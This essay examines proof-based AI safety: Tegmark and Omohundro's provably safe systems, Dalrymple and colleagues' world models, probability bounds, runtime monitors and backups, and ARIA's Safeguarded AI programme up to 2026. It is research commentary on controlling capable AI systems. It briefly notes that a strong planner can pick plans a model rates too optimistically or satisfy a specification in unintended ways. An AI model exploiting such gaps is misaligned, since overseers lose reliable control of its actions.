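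The specification may also fail to express what people want. Smith imagines a program that must find two numbers whose product is 14. It answers 1 and 14, which meets the specification, although its author wanted 2 and 7. If the author adds that neither number may be 1, the program can answer −1 and −14. Someone ordering a refrigerator has the same problem on a larger scale, since hardly anyone would think to specify that it must not fling objects across the room. The moon case was different because the designers knew what they wanted but left something out of their model.

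Smith also thought that simulations couldn't show whether a model fits the world, because simulations are themselves based on models. Finding out requires using the system in the world, so he regarded a proof as extra insurance, not a substitute for experience. He still valued proofs, mainly because trying to write one makes programmers state their model clearly and often exposes mistakes. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson later made a similar argument about the limits of proofs, writing that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models", as quoted by the blogger egdaylight.

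### "The only path"

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) go much further in *Provably safe systems*, arguing that proof is the only path that guarantees control of an AI more capable than people, because "no matter how superintelligent an AI is, it can't do what's provably impossible". They propose that powerful computer chips should run a program only after checking an accompanying proof that it meets its specification. Checking a proof takes little computation, and one existing checker is only about 300 lines long. They expect that most of these programs would not be neural networks, which seem too messy to verify. Instead, AI would discover useful methods, and people or other AI systems would turn them into ordinary code with proofs.

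They apply this to a case where terrorists try to use AI to design and release a virus. The design program would produce only what it could prove safe for humans, and the machine that makes DNA and the drones meant to spread the virus would run only when given a proof of safety. They believe people can model physical, digital and social systems precisely enough for this.

A proof that a DNA sequence is harmless would need a model of what it does in a human body. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes of the life of one unusually simple bacterial cell, whereas a human body has tens of trillions of more complicated cells. Dalrymple and colleagues, including Tegmark and Omohundro, accept that even a perfect theory of physics doesn't settle whether a molecule is toxic to people. Toxicity also depends on facts about human cells that someone has to observe.

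Proving that a program can't cause damage elsewhere is also much harder than proving that nobody can break into it, because the developer would need to describe everything the program might affect, instead of just the program and its surroundings. For example, a series of its requests could look ordinary but trigger an unknown fault in a stranger's database, and no proof could exclude this without a description of that database, including its faults.

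A sceptic can add that drones and DNA machines don't come with such proofs today, although a proof that a drone can't crash would be worth a lot of money. Supporters answer that AI is making proofs much easier to produce, and that engineers can design new systems to be easy to verify. Both answers are convincing for software, where AI models already write some programs and proofs together, but making proofs easier to produce doesn't provide a model of the human body.

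### One percent of doubt

Suppose a verifier proves that the probability of harm is at most 10^-9 if the world model is adequate, which here means accurate enough for the proved limit to hold in reality. Suppose also that there is a 1 percent chance that the model is inadequate. Then

P(harm) ≤ P(harm if the model is adequate) + P(the model is inadequate) = 0.000000001 + 0.01,

or about 1 percent. A better proof, with a limit of 10^-12, would make almost no difference. Halving the doubt about the model would halve the overall limit.

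The calculation makes the worst-case assumption that an inadequate model always leads to harm. If it led to harm only once in 1,000 times, the overall probability would be about one in 100,000. But a proof that assumes the model is adequate can't establish the 1-in-1,000 rate, which has to come from other evidence.

A 1 percent doubt about the model applies to all the trips together, because they all depend on the same model. The chance of any harm in 1,000 trips is therefore still at most about 1 percent, whereas an independent 1 percent chance of harm on each trip would make harm almost certain. But if the model has a serious flaw, every car shares it, and many could crash in the same conditions on the same day.

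As with a rare fault in a program, experience can reduce this doubt only if the flaw would probably have appeared by then.

Dalrymple and colleagues give a formula for a different kind of error, one that can arise afresh at any moment, such as when the weather suddenly changes. If the model has a probability of at most ε of being wrong at each step, given that it has been right so far, a plan that is provably safe for n steps will really be safe with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. If ε is one in a million, this minimum is 99.9 percent over 1,000 steps, but only 37 percent over a million. The formula doesn't suit a lasting flaw, which is either in the model from the start or not there at all.

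### Larger models and several models

A developer can protect a proof against wrong assumptions by making the model allow for more than can really happen. In the motorway example, the model could let the front car stop instantly. The rear car would then need a gap of 90 metres, and the proof would still hold in the case of the fallen tree. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this approach for modelling people, whose behaviour is hard to predict. The model lists things a person might do without assigning probabilities to them, and the verifier has to check them all.

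This makes the system less useful. The car now stays nearly three times as far behind, and other drivers will keep moving into the gap. A model in which any pedestrian may jump into the road would force the car to crawl through every town. If a model allows for too many possibilities, hardly any useful action can be proved safe. A model that allows for a wide range of possibilities in one respect can also still be wrong in another. For example, the 90 metres are only enough if the car's own brakes work as the model assumes.

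A developer can also use several models and weight each by how likely it is to be right. Suppose one model has a weight of 99 percent and gives a probability of harm of one in a billion, and another has a weight of 1 percent and gives a probability of one in 1,000. The overall probability, which now accounts for doubt about the models, is about one in 100,000. If nobody can justify the weights, the verifier can instead use the worst result from a set of models. Neither method covers a possibility that is missing from all the models, as the moon would be if the designers had forgotten it.

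In complicated settings, people will need machine learning to build the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that machine learning systems often make confident mistakes in new situations, and that weighing all possible models exactly usually takes too much computation.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add in *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of learned world models, that accurate predictions alone don't make a system safe. Small errors can accumulate over a long series of predictions, and a program that searches for the best plan can choose plans whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. A model that is right about 999 plans in 1,000 may therefore be wrong much more often about the plans the system picks. Dalrymple and colleagues have a similar worry about specifications, which need to be highly accurate when a strong planner searches for ways to satisfy them.

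### Monitors and short proofs

While the system is running, a developer can also watch for signs that the model is wrong. The self-driving car in the proposal has monitors that check whether the model's assumptions still hold, and switches to a backup system if they don't. The backup has a shorter list of safety rules and makes weaker assumptions about the road. It has to do more than turn off the main system, because a car moving at 30 metres per second without a driver is unsafe.

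If monitoring prevented harm in 90 percent of the cases where the model was inadequate, the overall limit in the earlier calculation would fall from about 1 percent to about 0.1 percent, but the 90 percent figure would have to come from testing. Monitoring also works only if there is a detectable warning early enough to prevent harm. A car's sensors can detect that its wheels are slipping, but nothing would show that a DNA machine's model of disease was wrong until somebody fell ill.

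The developer can deploy the system for a limited period and let it continue only after a new verification. This makes each proof easier because it covers less time. But a thousand short deployments expose people to about as much risk as one deployment of the same total length, unless someone uses the breaks to check and correct the world model.

Some tasks hardly need a world model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest building computers that nobody can log into without the right password, DNA synthesis machines that can't make listed pathogens, and AI chips with a remote off switch. Tegmark and Omohundro also recommend starting with computer security. A DNA synthesis machine that compares each order with a list needs no theory of disease, although a dangerous sequence that isn't on the list would get through. Proofs about such devices still depend on assumptions about the hardware, which attackers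 have exploited to break into formally verified systems.

### Assumptions that a regulator can read

Dalrymple and colleagues point out that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world. Building a world model at least requires developers to write those assumptions down, so a regulator can read and challenge them. In the motorway example, an outside engineer could quickly see from the model that nobody had allowed for the fallen tree. A developer who reports only a million miles without an incident doesn't have to say which road conditions the car never encountered.

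They also argue that an AI can be very dangerous only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, and that if such an AI is possible, people can build accurate enough world models too. This doesn't quite follow. An attacker needs to understand only the part of the world that one successful plan relies on, while a verifier must account for every plan the system might choose. The AI's knowledge may also be in a form that nobody can inspect, and some disasters need no reliable plan at all.

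Another argument is that a world model may be much simpler than the AI it is used to check. For example, the rules of chess fit on a page, but a program that plays chess well is complicated. This argument is persuasive for a power grid or a car's brakes, but less so for the effects of advice. Dalrymple and colleagues say that specifying exactly when a chatbot's advice is harmful would require a very detailed world model, because harm can depend on many facts in complicated ways.

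### Testing the brakes instead of the driver

With a proof of this kind, developers test the assumptions instead of the complete system. For the motorway proof, they have to measure how well the brakes work and how quickly the car reacts. These tests have the usual statistical limits. If the brakes meet the requirement in all of 3,000 emergency stops, up to about 0.1 percent of stops could still fall short, which is a million times the 10^-9 in the earlier example.

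This is still often an improvement. Testers can measure how strongly the car brakes, so they learn more than whether it passed. If the weakest of the 3,000 stops was well above the requirement, a failure is much less likely than the 0.1 percent limit suggests, provided the tests included wet and icy roads. Brake tests also remain valid when the developer changes the driving software, whereas a million test miles are evidence only about the version that drove them. Dalrymple and colleagues expect this kind of reuse to make proof cheaper in the long run than a new set of evaluations for every system.

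Road tests, on the other hand, can expose assumptions nobody knew they had made. A car on a public road may encounter a fallen tree even if no engineer thought of one, and the radar in Greenland detected the moon soon after it was installed. A developer who relies on a proof therefore has good reason to keep testing the whole system in the conditions where people will use it.

Proof has a clear advantage when the assumptions are few, measurable and easy to monitor. When the world model has to predict how a body reacts to a virus or how people act on advice, that model may be as hard to test as the AI itself.

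### ARIA's programme in 2026

Britain has a public research programme, Safeguarded AI, based on these ideas. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set it up to combine world models and proofs in a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would reduce the risks of other AI agents. ARIA hoped this would lead to numerical safety guarantees like those for nuclear power and passenger aviation. The programme was to develop a language for writing world models and checking proofs, AI that helps experts build such models, and practical applications. Dalrymple was its first director.

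In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains why the agency called off its search for a team to do the machine-learning part shortly before applications closed. General-purpose AI models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought they would soon have many of the necessary abilities, so the programme concentrated on its tools instead. Proof works best on narrow tasks, and his leading idea for a demonstration was one of these, a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which now often connect over the internet.

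Dalrymple himself now doubts that full guarantees will arrive in time. In an interview with the *Guardian*, summarised in Storyboard18's *World running out of time for AI safety* (2026), he said the most realistic course was to control and limit the harm from AI. Antena 3's *Omenirea e într-o cursă contracronometru cu AI* reports that he thought economic pressure made it unlikely that the necessary science would be ready. He has since moved to an advisory role, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*.

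His successor, Nora Ammann, sets out new plans in *Safeguarded AI*, a programme document from May 2026. According to Ammann, ARIA had set aside £18 million for machine learning but decided to spend it on the tools instead. She also thinks it less likely that countries will agree in time to put powerful AI behind gatekeepers, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity. As AI systems write more of the proofs, Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions around them. She therefore wants tools that help people find hidden assumptions, and monitors that compare the model with what happens while a system runs.

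These are still mostly aims. ARIA cites HACMS, an earlier programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, as evidence that formally verified software can resist attack. When Ammann wrote, Safeguarded AI had fully funded its work on tools but had not yet allocated all the money for applications. The programme is due to end in late 2027, and Ammann expects its most important applications to come after that. ARIA opened another round of funding applications in September 2026, with decisions due by the end of November.
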